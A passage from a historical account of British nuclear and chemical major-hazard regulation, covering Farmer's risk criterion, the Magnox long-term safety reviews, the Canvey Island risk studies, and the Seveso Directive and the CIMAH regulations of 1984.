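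Horobin wanted licences that could change because the original justification for running the reactors at the higher temperature had been wrong, and only experience had exposed the mistake. Inspectors and operators were also reassessing every station through the annual checks long before the standard conditions of the 1990s.

### Farmer's criterion

Designers had usually justified a reactor by choosing the worst accident they considered credible, the "design basis accident", and showing that the plant could withstand it. The result depended heavily on which accidents they counted as credible. According to Nuclear News, F. R. Farmer, who worked on reactor safety at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was dissatisfied with how arbitrary this was. At an International Atomic Energy Agency conference in 1967, Farmer proposed that engineers instead estimate the probability and consequences of a whole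 range of accidents. Small, frequent accidents might do more harm in the long run than the single disaster on which designers had concentrated.

Farmer drew a graph with the size of a release along the bottom and its frequency up the side. The size was in curies, an older unit of radioactivity, of iodine-131, the isotope that had contaminated milk after the Windscale fire. A sloping line marked the limit. An accident whose estimated size and frequency put it below the line was acceptable, and one above the line was not. The sloping line has the formula

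f = k / C^1.5

where C is the size of the release, f is the highest permitted frequency per year for one reactor, and k is a constant that sets the height of the line. When both scales are logarithmic, so that each step along them multiplies the value by ten, the line is straight and has a slope of −1.5.

For a release ten times larger, the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. Suppose, for illustration, that the line permitted a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years. It would then permit a release of 10,000 curies only once in about 32,000 years. Averaged over time, the smaller accident would release 1 curie a year and the larger one about 0.3. Farmer therefore wanted large accidents to be rare enough that they contributed less to the average release than small ones did. As an overall target, he suggested fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year for each reactor,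 or less than one in a century.

Later British papers gave the line a slope of −1, which explains why descriptions of it conflict. With that slope, a release ten times larger need only be ten times rarer, and accidents of every size on the line contribute equally to the average. Beninson and Lindell describe this version in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, and complain that early users of the line left it unclear whether it applied to each possible accident separately or to all accidents together.

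The difference could be large. Suppose a reactor has 20 separate faults, each of which could release 10,000 curies once in 33,000 years. Each fault passes in the illustration above, but together they would produce a release of that size about once in 1,650 years. *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation* (Okrent, 1975) warned about this problem. Some engineers were calculating a reactor's total risk from the area under the line, but that area is a safe upper limit only if it is at least as large as the real total, found by multiplying the size of each accident by its frequency and adding the results. Farmer had assumed that only a few accidents would lie close to the line, which may be true of a particular reactor but has to be shown.

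Averages are also a poor guide to extremely rare disasters. Beninson and Lindell take an example from a German study, in which an accident would give a population a combined radiation dose of 420 million man-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses). Its estimated probability was about 2 in 100 billion a year for one reactor. Multiplying the two gives a tiny average of 0.008 man-rem a year, but the population would never receive that dose, because in any year the dose is either zero or 420 million man-rem. They argue that when the probability is this low, decision-makers should consider it separately from the size of the dose.

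At the same conference, Adams and Stone of the Central Electricity Generating Board also proposed a numerical limit, that a reactor should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's chance of dying in a given year. They argued that people would not notice the increase because death rates already varied by more than that across the British Isles. They did not explain how an operator would prove that its reactor met the limit. Farmer's line raised the same difficulty, because engineers had little data on rare failures and could overlook some of the ways an accident might start. According to Nuclear News, their early estimates were useful mainly for comparing designs.

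Critchley was more sceptical still. He argued that a catastrophe of this kind is a unique event, so there is no stable record of past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Engineers can remove the accident sequences they identify, he thought, but prevention depends mostly on good inspection of the running plant. The Magnox bolts support his point, since no advance estimate could have included a form of oxidation that nobody had noticed. Farmer's approach is still useful, because even a rough estimate can show that one part of a design is much weaker than the rest, and an inspector with limited time needs to know that.

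### The Safety Assessment Principles of 1979

In 1979 the inspectorate began to issue Safety Assessment Principles, which set out what inspectors expected of an operator's engineering and risk assessment. The last Magnox station had opened eight years earlier, so inspectors had judged the whole first generation of power stations without these principles. Operators worked to their own standards, and inspectors used the principles to decide whether the result was good enough. Brookes-Mann says the principles have always been non-prescriptive.

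Current inspectors may object to a design even when its calculated risk is low enough. When they assessed the EPR, a foreign reactor design, the calculations for its control and instrumentation systems met the numerical criteria, but the inspectors objected that the systems were too complex and too similar to one another. They were presumably concerned that one mistake could disable several systems, which a calculation can easily miss. The safety argument for the AP1000, another foreign design, relied on certain joints leaking before they broke, which would warn the operators. The inspectors challenged this as a minor extra precaution, too weak to support a major part of the case. Brookes-Mann expected the designers to resolve both problems. These assessments show what the principles had become decades after 1979, and the first inspectors may have used them differently.

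Non-prescriptive principles favour companies that have already been through the process. Britain has no approved code of practice for nuclear safety cases, so each operator has to interpret the principles for itself. Brookes-Mann observes that established operators copy what inspectors accepted in the past, while newcomers use published guidance to work out what inspectors want. Some newcomers rely on the guides written for the inspectors themselves. For decades this mattered little, because the operators were public bodies and understood the regulator well. Brookes-Mann suggests that a code would help the private companies now entering the industry, but concedes that without one, operators have to understand their own reasoning.

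### The long-term reviews of the Magnox stations

By the late 1980s the oldest Magnox stations had been running for 25 years or more. The operators carried out a Long Term Safety Review of each station at about that age, completing all the reviews between 1987 and 1995. Each review had to confirm that the station was still safe, identify anything that might limit its remaining life, and compare the station with modern standards, namely the Safety Assessment Principles. To run a station beyond 30 years, the operator needed a further review and HSE's agreement.

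The comparison with modern standards was the most demanding part. The Health and Safety Executive defended it as a way of finding where an old design needed strengthening, but decided that it would be unreasonable to expect old reactors to comply fully. The operator had to produce an acceptable safety case and make every reasonably practicable improvement. This was a sensible use of the British legal standard, since rebuilding a reactor near the end of its life could easily cost far more than the risk justified. It also meant that people living near an old station might have less protection than those near a new one.

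For each station reviewed, the operator sent HSE more than 40 detailed reports, with supporting references. The inspectors soon noticed that the same questions kept coming up, and HSE dealt with the common ones together under 12 headings, including pressure vessels, shutdown systems, fire, earthquakes and ageing. This saved work and let the younger stations benefit early from problems found at the older ones. The operators and HSE agreed improvement programmes, including work on the shutdown systems and better protection for the boilers' water supplies. HSE completed the work on common issues in 1994, about seven years after the first reviews.

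At Trawsfynydd in Wales, the inspectors rejected the case made by the operator, Nuclear Electric. The station's two steel pressure vessels had received more than twice as much neutron radiation as those of any other Magnox station, because of the design of the reactor cores. Neutrons gradually make steel brittle, and a brittle vessel can crack suddenly. Nuclear Electric cited the cautious original design, a pressure test done before the reactors first started, inspection results, the steel's tolerance of defects and leak detection equipment. It also argued that it understood how radiation damaged the steel and that the vessels were warm enough in normal operation to remain ductile, so the steel would bend before it broke.

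The inspectors were most concerned about the evidence on the steel itself. Nuclear Electric had tested relatively few samples and extrapolated from them to the whole of both vessels. The inspectors concluded that the caution elsewhere in the case did not make up for this. Nuclear Electric could have produced more data but judged the cost prohibitive, and on 20 July 1993 it announced that the station would close.

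Nobody had shown that the vessels were dangerous. If the inspectors had been required to prove danger, Trawsfynydd might well have kept running, because the missing data would have weakened their case instead of the company's. The Health and Safety Executive presents the closure as an economic decision and says that an operator will normally close a station when establishing the safety case for the next period would cost more than the station would earn. That is accurate, but the company faced this cost because the regulator had rejected weaker evidence.

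At Sizewell A, on the Suffolk coast, the operator followed up its long-term review by examining the boiler shell welds during a shutdown that began at the end of 1995. The first reactor's boilers were sound, but three of the second's had significant defects, and that reactor was still shut in 1998 while the company worked on the problem. The review had led to an inspection that found physical faults, which is better evidence of the reviews' value than the number of reports they produced.

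### The Sizewell B inquiry

The Generating Board's plan for a new station next to Sizewell A brought the inspectors' methods under public examination. Sizewell B would be Britain's first commercial pressurised water reactor, based on an established American design, whereas the inspectorate had developed while regulating gas-cooled reactors. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry into the plan between 1983 and 1985.

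Layfield proposed that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) work out and publish guidance on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable, both for individuals and for society, covering workers as well as the public. Until then, HSE had been deciding whether stations were safe enough without publishing such guidance. It responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it issued for public consultation in 1988. It published a revised version in 1992, after considering the public's comments and the findings of another inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

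HSE later acknowledged that public inquiries had examined its methods in depth and greatly influenced its standards. The licensing process had not required HSE to publish a view on tolerable risk, and the pressure to do so came from a planning inquiry. Such inquiries dealt with proposals for new stations, so existing ones were not guaranteed the same scrutiny.

The new guidance still came largely from the regulator. HSE's director general, J. D. Rimington, chaired the working group that produced it, and the chief inspector of nuclear installations was a member. This gave the document authority with the inspectors who would have to apply it, but did not settle who would check their performance. Critchley had raised this question in a thesis in December 1984, while the inquiry was sitting. Critchley considered the inspectorate a model of good engineering inspection, but argued that such bodies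 lack accountability and cannot measure how well they are doing. Critchley recommended independent appraisal using signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer tells real signals from background noise. The appraisal would count both the dangerous faults inspectors missed and the harmless ones they treated as dangerous.

HSE answered part of this criticism by publishing more. It published its findings on the problems common to the Magnox stations and on individual stations, and announced the results of later reviews in press releases that summarised the main safety issues. The exception was Trawsfynydd, where HSE did not publish the findings of the long-term review. The station closed before HSE had finished its report.

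## How Britain identified its hazardous chemical sites after Flixborough

When the Flixborough plant exploded in 1974, no authority in Britain had a list of the chemical sites that could kill people outside their boundaries. Williams (1992), in *Major Hazards*, traces factory inspectors' concern about such sites to the chief inspector's annual reports for 1967 and 1971, and notes that the inspectors had been studying accidents abroad. The nearest thing to a register was the local licensing of petroleum and similar liquids, which had proved ineffective at Flixborough. Sir Bernard Braine, the MP for Canvey Island in Essex, told the Commons in May 1975 that people had too easily assumed that licensing took care of fire and safety, and that "the buck was passed" (Hansard, 1975). Earlier that month a minister had explained (Hansard, 1975) that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was advising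 local authorities about the risks in particular cases, but this helped only where somebody had already noticed a problem.

### The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards

After the explosion, the government announced an expert committee, which became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In its first report, in 1976, the committee proposed a three-part strategy of identification, prevention and control, and mitigation. For identification, an operator would have to recognise that its site held a major hazard and notify the authorities. For prevention and control, it would have to assess what could go wrong, and how badly, and then take suitable precautions. To mitigate accidents that still happened, planning authorities would keep homes away from dangerous plants, companies and public bodies would prepare emergency plans, and neighbours would learn in advance what to do.

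The committee defined a major hazard by quantity. It proposed a list of named substances, each with a threshold above which an accident could do serious harm outside the site. Quantity is a crude measure, since a well-run plant with 30 tonnes of a gas may be safer than a badly run one with 10. But a company can weigh its stock without first agreeing with an inspector about how an accident might begin, so the rule works even for operators who have never considered how one could happen.

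The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, welcomed the report and allowed three months for comments before deciding what to do. In October 1976 Dennis Skinner, MP for Bolsover in Derbyshire, asked whether ministers were satisfied with a plan for the local Coalite works to continue making TCDD, the dioxin released at Seveso that July. The answer (Hansard, 1976) was that nobody could yet say how the committee's proposals would apply to any particular plant.

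The second report, in 1979, gave more detail on how a company should assess its hazards. An appendix contained model licence conditions, like those used for nuclear sites. The government had not decided to license chemical plants, but the committee suggested that companies could treat the conditions as a code of practice whether or not it did. Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, quotes the condition on assessment. A company had to show that it had removed each hazard it had identified or had reduced the risk to a "minimal" level, meaning at least as low as in good modern industrial practice. It could do this by following a recognised code, by special testing or by calculation. If codes and testing were not enough, it was to use numbers "whenever meaningful", estimating the consequences and frequency of an accident and comparing them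 with the risks people normally run.

Lees, a chemical engineer at Loughborough, pointed out that "whenever meaningful" left the first judgment to the company. The condition also did not specifically require an estimate of accidents that might kill many members of the public, and the codes it relied on were not written mainly for major hazards. A company could also meet the definition of "minimal" by matching good practice in its industry, even if the whole industry had overlooked a danger.

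The first regulations were in force by the time of the third report, in 1984. *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, by Barrell of HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit, lists the report's four elements of control as identification, recognition, elimination or reduction of probability, and assessment and mitigation of consequences. Many of those responsible for chemical processes were physicists, biologists or other kinds of engineer, and the committee wanted their professional institutions to follow the chemical engineers' example and make sure their members understood safety. The report also recommended further investigation of the transport of dangerous substances, which a list of fixed sites would not cover.

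### The hazard survey

In 1978 the Commission published draft Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey) Regulations, under which a company's duties would depend on how much hazardous material it held. Smaller sites would only have to notify HSE. A company with at least ten times the notifiable quantity would have to survey its hazards and precautions in detail and submit the result, and some installations would need a still more detailed assessment.

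Barrell explains in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)* that HSE expected a company to begin by deciding which parts of its site to survey together, assuming the largest stock that each could hold. If a reactor leaked and nobody could quickly shut it off from its feed vessel, both might empty, so they counted as one hazard. To leave a vessel out, the company had to show that the vessel was sufficiently unlikely to interact with the others. Companies that shared a pipeline would have to do a joint survey unless they could reliably isolate their own plants.

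The survey next had to cover how material might escape. HSE would want to know whether the company had found every cause of a runaway reaction, whether the instruments would detect a fault in time, whether the staff were competent, and whether the company controlled changes to the plant. The last question applied directly to the by-pass at Flixborough. The survey then had to cover whether the escaped material might burn, explode or drift away as a toxic cloud, and who was nearby. An evacuation plan might save people from a drifting cloud but would be of little use against a fireball.

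HSE had already carried out a few surveys of this kind and received others from companies, with mixed results. Some managers had simply circulated questions to their staff, who might not reply. Others had used checklists, which could miss hazards nobody had thought to list. More thorough companies had assembled a team to go through the plant diagram line by line, asking what would happen if there were too much flow, too little, or the wrong substance. A few had drawn fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Barrell considered these generally reliable but slow and expensive.

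The companies' unsupported assumptions worried Barrell more than their choice of method. Some listed corrosion, runaway reactions and operator error as possible causes of an accident without explanation. Others pursued a few of the causes they listed and dropped the rest without giving a reason. Checking the key assumptions would have taken HSE a disproportionate amount of effort, so it proposed to agree acceptable ones with industry at an early date.

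Chemical companies were wary of arguing about risk in public. According to Lees, they had adopted quantified assessment for their own engineering, for example when ICI designed automatic shutdown systems for its ethylene oxide plant, but hesitated to use it to defend a plant to its neighbours. The nuclear industry had been more willing to do so. HSE became increasingly critical of the chemical companies' reluctance because it tended to end up making their case for them. Lees thought this undesirable. People living near a plant might reasonably doubt a regulator that seemed to be the plant's advocate.

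The survey did not become law in this form because the European Commission had signalled that it would propose a directive on industrial hazards. The discussions in Brussels were still informal in May 1978, but Hansard (1978) records that the HSE officials taking part knew the directive and any British regulations had to be compatible. Britain therefore went ahead with notification alone and left the survey for the European negotiations.

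### The 1982 notification rules

The Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982, which took effect in 1983, required operators to notify HSE if a site held at least the listed quantity of a substance. *Schedule 1 List of Hazardous Substances* has 31 named entries and four general classes of flammable material. The table gives some of the quantities, with the level at which the abandoned hazard survey would have applied if it had used the same list.

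| Substance | Notification (tonnes) | Hazard survey, at ten times the quantity (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 2 | 20 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 100 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas under pressure | 25 | 250 |
| Ammonia | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flammable liquids with a flash point below 21°C, if no other class covers them | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The threshold for notification depended on a substance's condition as well as its identity. For liquefied petroleum gas, it doubled to 50 tonnes if the operator kept the gas refrigerated at low pressure, presumably because it would then escape more slowly. The 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane stored at Flixborough weighed roughly 1,200 tonnes, well below the 10,000-tonne threshold for an ordinary flammable liquid. But the cyclohexane in the reactors was under pressure and far above its normal boiling point, and the threshold for liquids in that state was only 25 tonnes.

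By December 1984, operators had notified HSE of about 1,750 installations. HSE passed the details to local authorities and emergency services, and changes in planning law required councils to consult it about developments on or near the sites. HSE had been giving such advice informally since the 1970s. At first it used a blanket zone around each site. It then based the zone on how far a fire or gas cloud could reach, and was beginning to allow for how likely an accident was. Barrell admitted that the process had been "a very public learning curve". Some people blamed HSE for blighting land and damaging the morale of people living nearby.

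Any threshold will treat similar sites differently. Barrell noted that 26 tonnes of butane is hardly more dangerous than 24 tonnes stored in the same way, though only the larger stock was notifiable. In *Flixborough Versus Seveso*, Wilson used past accidents and simple calculations to work out how much of each substance could damage an area of one square kilometre. The results broadly agreed with the quantities proposed for Britain, so those quantities were not arbitrary. Wilson also saw that toxic by-products might be hard to identify, and the 1982 list did omit dioxin. It also omitted trichlorophenol, the product that the Seveso factory was making, so the operator of an identical factory in Britain would have had to notify HSE only if the site held enough of another listed substance.

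### The Canvey Island studies

A notification gave HSE a site's location and tonnage, but no estimate of how likely the site was to hurt anyone. HSE had already attempted such an estimate for a whole industrial district, Canvey Island and neighbouring Thurrock on the Thames estuary. About 33,000 people lived on Canvey, close to large stores of oil, gas and chemicals, and the two roads off the island met at a single roundabout. Two companies had permission to build oil refineries there. In July 1974 Braine delayed Commons business with what he described as the longest backbench speech for over a century, and the government agreed to an inquiry into revoking one of the permissions. One of the inquiry's assessors suggested studying all the area's risks together, including the chance that a fire at one site would spread to another.

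HSE gave the work to the Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, whose own sites were still exempt from nuclear licensing law. The employment secretary, Albert Booth, called the study the first of its kind in the country and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). It took two years and cost £400,000.

The team visited each installation, identified the accidents that could cause multiple casualties, and estimated the probability and consequences of each. HSE asked it to err on the side of pessimism. The team based the probabilities mainly on past failures. Storage vessels had burst, pipelines had broken and trains had crashed before, though generally not with the worst results, so engineers could divide the number of failures by the years of operation. Lees notes that the Canvey report consequently contained hardly any fault trees. The Rasmussen report, an American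 study of nuclear reactors, contained many, because there had never been a meltdown with disastrous consequences and the analysts had to calculate its probability from the failures of individual parts.

Engineers can estimate an upper limit on a failure rate even from a record with no failures. If a type of vessel fails on average f times a year, the chance of seeing no failures in T vessel-years is e^(−fT). This chance drops to 5% when fT is about 3, so engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T. After 3,000 vessel-years without a failure, they could put the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year. A short record gives a higher limit, so a safe plant can look dangerous.

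HSE published the first report on 20 June 1978. As Braine summarised it in Hansard (1978), people in the area ran three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, and the recommended improvements would reduce the risk by 50%, and probably 75%. British Gas's methane terminal accounted for about a third of the risk from existing plants. The recommendations included higher containment walls around storage tanks and water sprays to dilute any hydrogen fluoride that escaped. British Gas agreed to empty a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas. HSE saw no safety reason to close the existing plants or stop the new refineries, provided the companies made the necessary changes.

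The team also found that none of the companies had made a "systematic attempt to examine and document those few potentially serious events" that might injure people living nearby. This is the best evidence that the hazard survey was needed, because these were large companies in a district already notorious for its dangers. According to Hansard (July 1978), most of the further work consisted of thorough assessments by the companies themselves.

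At a public meeting on Canvey, the report's authors faced about a thousand residents and, according to Braine, failed to convince them that more refineries would add little to the danger. Braine called this "a lunatic conclusion", because the islanders would run an above-average risk even after the improvements. By his own figures, that was true if the risk fell by half, to one and a half times the national level, but not if it fell by three-quarters. The junior minister Guy Barnett explained that HSE would accept the refineries only if the companies built them to its requirements. HSE also thought that the residents had no cause for fear, because the most likely outcome was that no industrial accident would hurt anyone outside the plants.

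Braine objected more strongly to the averages, because the study area was nine miles long and he thought that families next to the methane terminal might run ten times the normal risk, not three. Barnett replied that the team had assessed several places, five of them on Canvey and fairly close to the installations. Braine still wanted a fresh assessment for the nearest homes. He also complained that the report neglected evacuation and in most cases advised people to stay indoors with the windows shut. HSE proposed to discuss emergency planning and another road with the local authorities, and Barnett said the team were not experts on roads. The published report omitted a British Gas paper on whether liquefied natural gas could explode in the open. Ministers had said that including it would be "inappropriate", which did little to reassure people who already distrusted the company.

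HSE commissioned more work in response to criticism of the method and of the size of the risks. The second report, in 1981, revised the method and, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, found rather lower risks. Because the method had changed, the lower figures do not show how much safer the island had become. HSE's 1992 guidance on tolerable risk, which ONR now publishes, put the chance of an accident that killed or seriously injured 1,500 people or more at 1 in 5,000 a year after the improvements, or about 1% over 50 years. HSE described the estimate as more likely to be too high than too low. HSE relied mostly on negotiation to secure the improvements, and by October 1981 it had served three enforcement notices, all on one installation, and begun one prosecution, according to Hansard (1981).

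Lees doubted that better numbers would end such disputes. The data were sparse, the analysts had to make rather arbitrary assumptions, and casualty estimates were far higher than past accidents suggested. Objectors who accepted a low figure could still argue that any risk of so large a disaster was too great. Lees recommended paying more attention to near misses, because most hazards give several warnings before the worst accident.

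Canvey nevertheless became a standard for other places. In 1991 a government advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances treated the second report's results as the limit of what a local community should tolerate, and set the limit at a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident killing 500 people. For other numbers of deaths it used the formula

F = 0.1 / N

where F is the highest tolerable frequency per year of accidents that kill N people or more. An accident killing 100 could happen once in 1,000 years. This line has a slope of −1, like the later versions of Farmer's, so it does not demand extra caution about the largest disasters. The committee justified its starting point by the scrutiny that the Canvey work had received from public inquiries, ministers and Parliament. But the residents had never agreed to the risk, and the government's decision to let the plants continue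 is weak evidence that people elsewhere should accept as much. HSE used the same yardstick for nuclear power. Connor, in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, reports its calculation that 20 to 50 modern reactors would be about as likely as the Canvey installations to kill some hundreds of people.

### The making of the Seveso Directive

The European Commission proposed the directive in response to accidents in several countries. Williams mentions a gas explosion at Feyzin in France in 1966, which killed 17 people, a fire and explosion at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975, which killed 14, and the dioxin release at Seveso. Williams and Barrell both say the Advisory Committee's work had a major influence on the directive. Both were HSE officials and may have been inclined to overstate Britain's role, but the dates support them, since Britain had drafted its hazard survey before the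 talks in Brussels became formal.

The directive, adopted in June 1982, revived the idea behind the hazard survey by requiring operators with large enough quantities of dangerous substances to give the authorities a written account of their hazards and precautions. In Britain this account became the safety report. The directive also required several measures that Britain's notification rules lacked, including emergency plans, information for neighbours and the reporting of major accidents. It covered harm to the environment as well as to people, and by 1992 it listed 178 substances.

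In other respects the directive did less than the British committee had wanted. It did not control the building of homes near dangerous plants, which was central to the committee's idea of mitigation. The negotiators deliberately limited its scope to avoid overstretching scarce resources, and Williams acknowledged that an accident at a site outside the directive could still harm people off site. It exempted explosives, waste disposal and the chemical hazards of nuclear installations. Barrell thought there was a very good case for adding sulphur trioxide, which the British list already covered in quantities of 15 tonnes or more. British officials later complained that confusing wording made the directive hard to enforce.

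The directive also required only the sites with the heaviest duties to notify the authorities, so it could not replace the British list. Britain kept the 1982 notification rules alongside CIMAH. CIMAH was replaced in 1999, but the *Explanatory Note* to the new regulations still refers to sites covered by the 1982 rules.

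## What the 1984 regulations required a chemical site to write

The CIMAH Regulations, which implemented the Seveso Directive in British law, required a wide range of chemical sites to be able to show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whenever it asked, that they had identified their major accident hazards and controlled them. Only the few sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances also had to write a safety report, prepare an emergency plan and make sure that their neighbours knew what to do in an accident.

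The regulations are dated 4 December 1984, the day after gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Their contents were settled before the disaster, but MPs had Bhopal in mind when they debated the regulations in February 1985. John Prescott, the Labour MP for Hull East, moved that the House annul the regulations, mainly because he thought they covered too few sites. His motion failed by 140 votes to 40, according to Hansard.

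### Which sites owed which duties

Prescott told the Commons that in the mid-1970s officials had identified 5,000 places needing some form of control, and in 1982 they had identified 1,600, but the new regulations applied to only 250. In Humberside, his own area, the number fell from 42 under the 1982 notification rules to 12. Tony Baldry, a Conservative MP, called this misleading, because any manufacturer of certain dangerous substances would have to produce evidence of its precautions on request. The junior employment minister, Peter Bottomley, agreed with Baldry but then said the regulations covered "only the 250 most dangerous sites".

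The directive largely reconciles them. *Council Directive 82/501/EEC of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) applied the general duty to any listed type of process plant that used dangerous substances and could cause a major accident, with no minimum tonnage. A substance counted as dangerous if it was toxic, flammable or explosive enough. It could count as "very toxic", for example, if an oral dose of 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats in a trial. Baldry was therefore right about the general duty, and Prescott's figure of 250 was right for the sites that had to write reports.

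Sites that only stored chemicals came under separate rules. The Official Journal of the European Communities (1982) lists nine substances or groups of substances for these sites, each with a lower quantity at which the general duty applied and a higher one at which all the other duties applied too. CIMAH's second schedule contained this list, according to the UK Government's *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1990* (1990). The table gives some of the original quantities in tonnes.

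| Substance | Storage only: general duty | Storage only: all duties | Process plant: all duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 | 200 | 50 |
| Ammonia | 60 | 600 | 500 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flammable gases | 50 | 300 | 200 |
| Highly flammable liquids | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

For most of these substances the limit was lower in a process plant, presumably because heating, mixing and pumping a chemical create more ways for it to escape. For sulphur dioxide the limit was higher in a process plant, which the Council corrected in 1987. A company could not avoid the limits by dividing its stock, because installations it owned within about 500 metres of each other counted as one.

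The European quantities did not match those in Britain's 1982 notification rules, which required operators to tell HSE if they held 100 tonnes or more of ammonia. The operator of a depot with 80 tonnes therefore had to be ready to prove to HSE that the depot was safe, but neither set of rules required the operator to tell HSE about the ammonia.

Prescott also said that the regulations would not have covered Flixborough. He was wrong about the general duty, because the plant oxidised cyclohexane and oxidation was a listed process. He may have been right about the duty to write a report. The plant stored about 1,200 tonnes of cyclohexane, far below the 50,000-tonne threshold for highly flammable liquids. But the threshold was 200 tonnes for flammable liquids under high pressure and temperature, like those in the Flixborough reactors, so whether the plant needed a report would have depended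 on how much its heated part held.

The limit for a factory like the one near Seveso was one kilogram of the dioxin TCDD. By-products and residues counted towards the limits, which closed a gap in the British list of 1982. But a by-product counted only if it was present or somebody recognised that it might be. The lowest estimates of the dioxin released at Seveso are a few hundred grams, and chemists at the time did not understand how the reaction had started. An operator could honestly have concluded that its factory would never contain a kilogram of TCDD.

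The directive exempted military sites and "extraction and other mining operations", as well as the nuclear, explosives and waste sites already mentioned. On an ordinary reading, "extraction" includes oil and gas production.

### The general duty

A company under the general duty had to prove to the authorities "at any time" that it had identified its major accident hazards, taken appropriate safety measures, and given the people working on the site the information, training and equipment they needed to stay safe. The directive did not say what form the proof should take. A company could presumably have answered an inspector with drawings, maintenance records and a tour of the plant, without writing anything for the purpose.

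The company bore the burden of proof, as nuclear operators did. But a nuclear operator had to persuade the inspectors before it could restart a reactor, whereas a chemical company under the general duty could run its plant for years without anyone asking for proof.

The directive also required manufacturers to take "all the measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. Read literally, this would make every major accident a breach of the law. Williams says the British regulations acknowledged that a small risk of a devastating accident would remain even after a company had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. Britain thus interpreted the European duty by its usual legal standard, and the emergency plans were meant to deal with the remaining risk.

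The company had to report any major accident to HSE, which passed the details to the European Commission for a register from which other countries could learn. The standard form covered the substances released, the casualties and the cause, with a box to tick if the cause was unknown. Williams reports a belief that accidents were under-reported on a large scale across the Community in the directive's first ten years, and says negotiators wanted a sharper definition of "major accident" to prevent this.

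### The contents of the report

Regulation 7 required the larger sites to write a report. According to Williams, the report had to cover the dangerous substances, the installation, the management system, the major accidents that could happen there, and the company's precautions to prevent them and limit the harm. These headings broadly follow the directive, which set out in more detail what the authorities should receive.

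The directive required the company to give each substance's composition, main impurities and behaviour in normal use, and the forms it might take in foreseeable abnormal conditions. The quantity had to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. For the installation, the company had to give the location, the local weather, the number of people exposed to the hazard and the parts of the plant most important for safety. It also had to describe "the conditions under which a major accident could occur" and its precautions against them.

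The directive had no separate heading for the management system. It required only a description of the arrangements for keeping the necessary technical equipment available and dealing with malfunctions. The British requirement to describe management was more directly relevant to Flixborough, where nobody on the site was qualified to question the by-pass pipe, a gap that a description of the equipment alone would not have shown.

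The directive required a company to describe how its chlorine, for example, might escape, but not to estimate how likely this was. Williams recalls that early discussions between HSE and industry covered whether quantified risk assessment was necessary, how far companies had to assess the consequences of an accident and how much detail to give. The first question would have needed little discussion if the regulations had clearly required probabilities. Companies also worried that a report might expose a weakness in an old plant and oblige them to fit new safety devices.

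It is less clear whether the report had to argue that the site's precautions were good enough. Most of the directive's list consists of descriptions, and a company could supply them all without making that argument. But the company also had the general duty to prove that its safety measures were appropriate. Together, the two duties come close to requiring a safety case, but the law did not require the company to meet both in one document. A report could describe the site fully and still leave the reader to work out whether the site was safe. Williams says that the European Commission's proposed replacement for the directive would make clear that hazard and risk assessments should cover the whole range of possible accidents, which suggests that the original wording allowed a narrower reading.

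A 98-page official guide, HMSO's *A guide to the control of industrial major accident hazards regulations 1984* (1985), gave companies some help in interpreting the regulations. David Crouch, a Conservative MP and chemical company director, welcomed it in the Commons because regulations "are often written for Parliament" and lawyers then have to interpret them. Even so, Williams says that the safety report at first caused more concern and difficulty than any other part of the regulations, and that it took a great deal of work for companies to write and for HSE to evaluate.

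### Updates, emergency plans and neighbours

The directive required companies to update the information in their reports periodically as technical knowledge and methods of assessing hazards improved. They also had to revise their safety measures when they made a change that could significantly affect a major accident hazard, and where necessary tell the authorities in advance. In Britain, regulation 8 covered updating, and regulation 9 allowed HSE to ask for more information.

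Nobody at Nypro saw that the by-pass pipe at Flixborough could cause a major accident, so the rule on changes would not have applied to it. A duty to report significant changes works when a company has a procedure for judging which changes are significant, and Nypro had none. An inspector might have learned this from a description of the management system before the reactor cracked.

Each of the larger sites had to prepare its own emergency plan and give the county authority the technical information it needed to write a second plan for the area outside the site. The authority could charge the company for this work. The rules did not require anyone to rehearse the plans, but Williams lists a requirement to test them among the changes proposed for the new directive.

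David Penhaligon, the Liberal MP for Truro, warned the Commons against "mistaking bureaucracy for safety". He argued that in an accident, someone who understands the chemicals must reach the emergency services within minutes. Large companies employed such people and small ones often did not, yet the regulations applied mostly to large companies. Bottomley replied that the aim was to make people anticipate the worst that could happen to them and try to prevent it. That is a reasonable defence of the report, but Bottomley did not answer Penhaligon's point about small sites, which had no duty to write one.

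The company also had to make sure that people living nearby knew about the hazard and what to do in an accident. Prescott complained that the company could inform them through the local authority rather than directly. He also quoted an editorial in the magazine *Health and Safety at Work*, in which Alex Crawford objected that neighbours had no right to challenge the company's account of the hazard, its safety measures or its instructions to them.

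Neighbours had no right to read the report. The directive let the authorities use a company's information only for the purpose for which they had requested it. According to Prescott, HSE could not even tell MPs which sites in their constituencies the new regulations covered. Bottomley said the Health and Safety Commission would issue a discussion document on disclosure the following month. Until the law changed, HSE would be the report's main reader, and neighbours would depend on HSE to notice anything the company had left out.

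### When the reports were due

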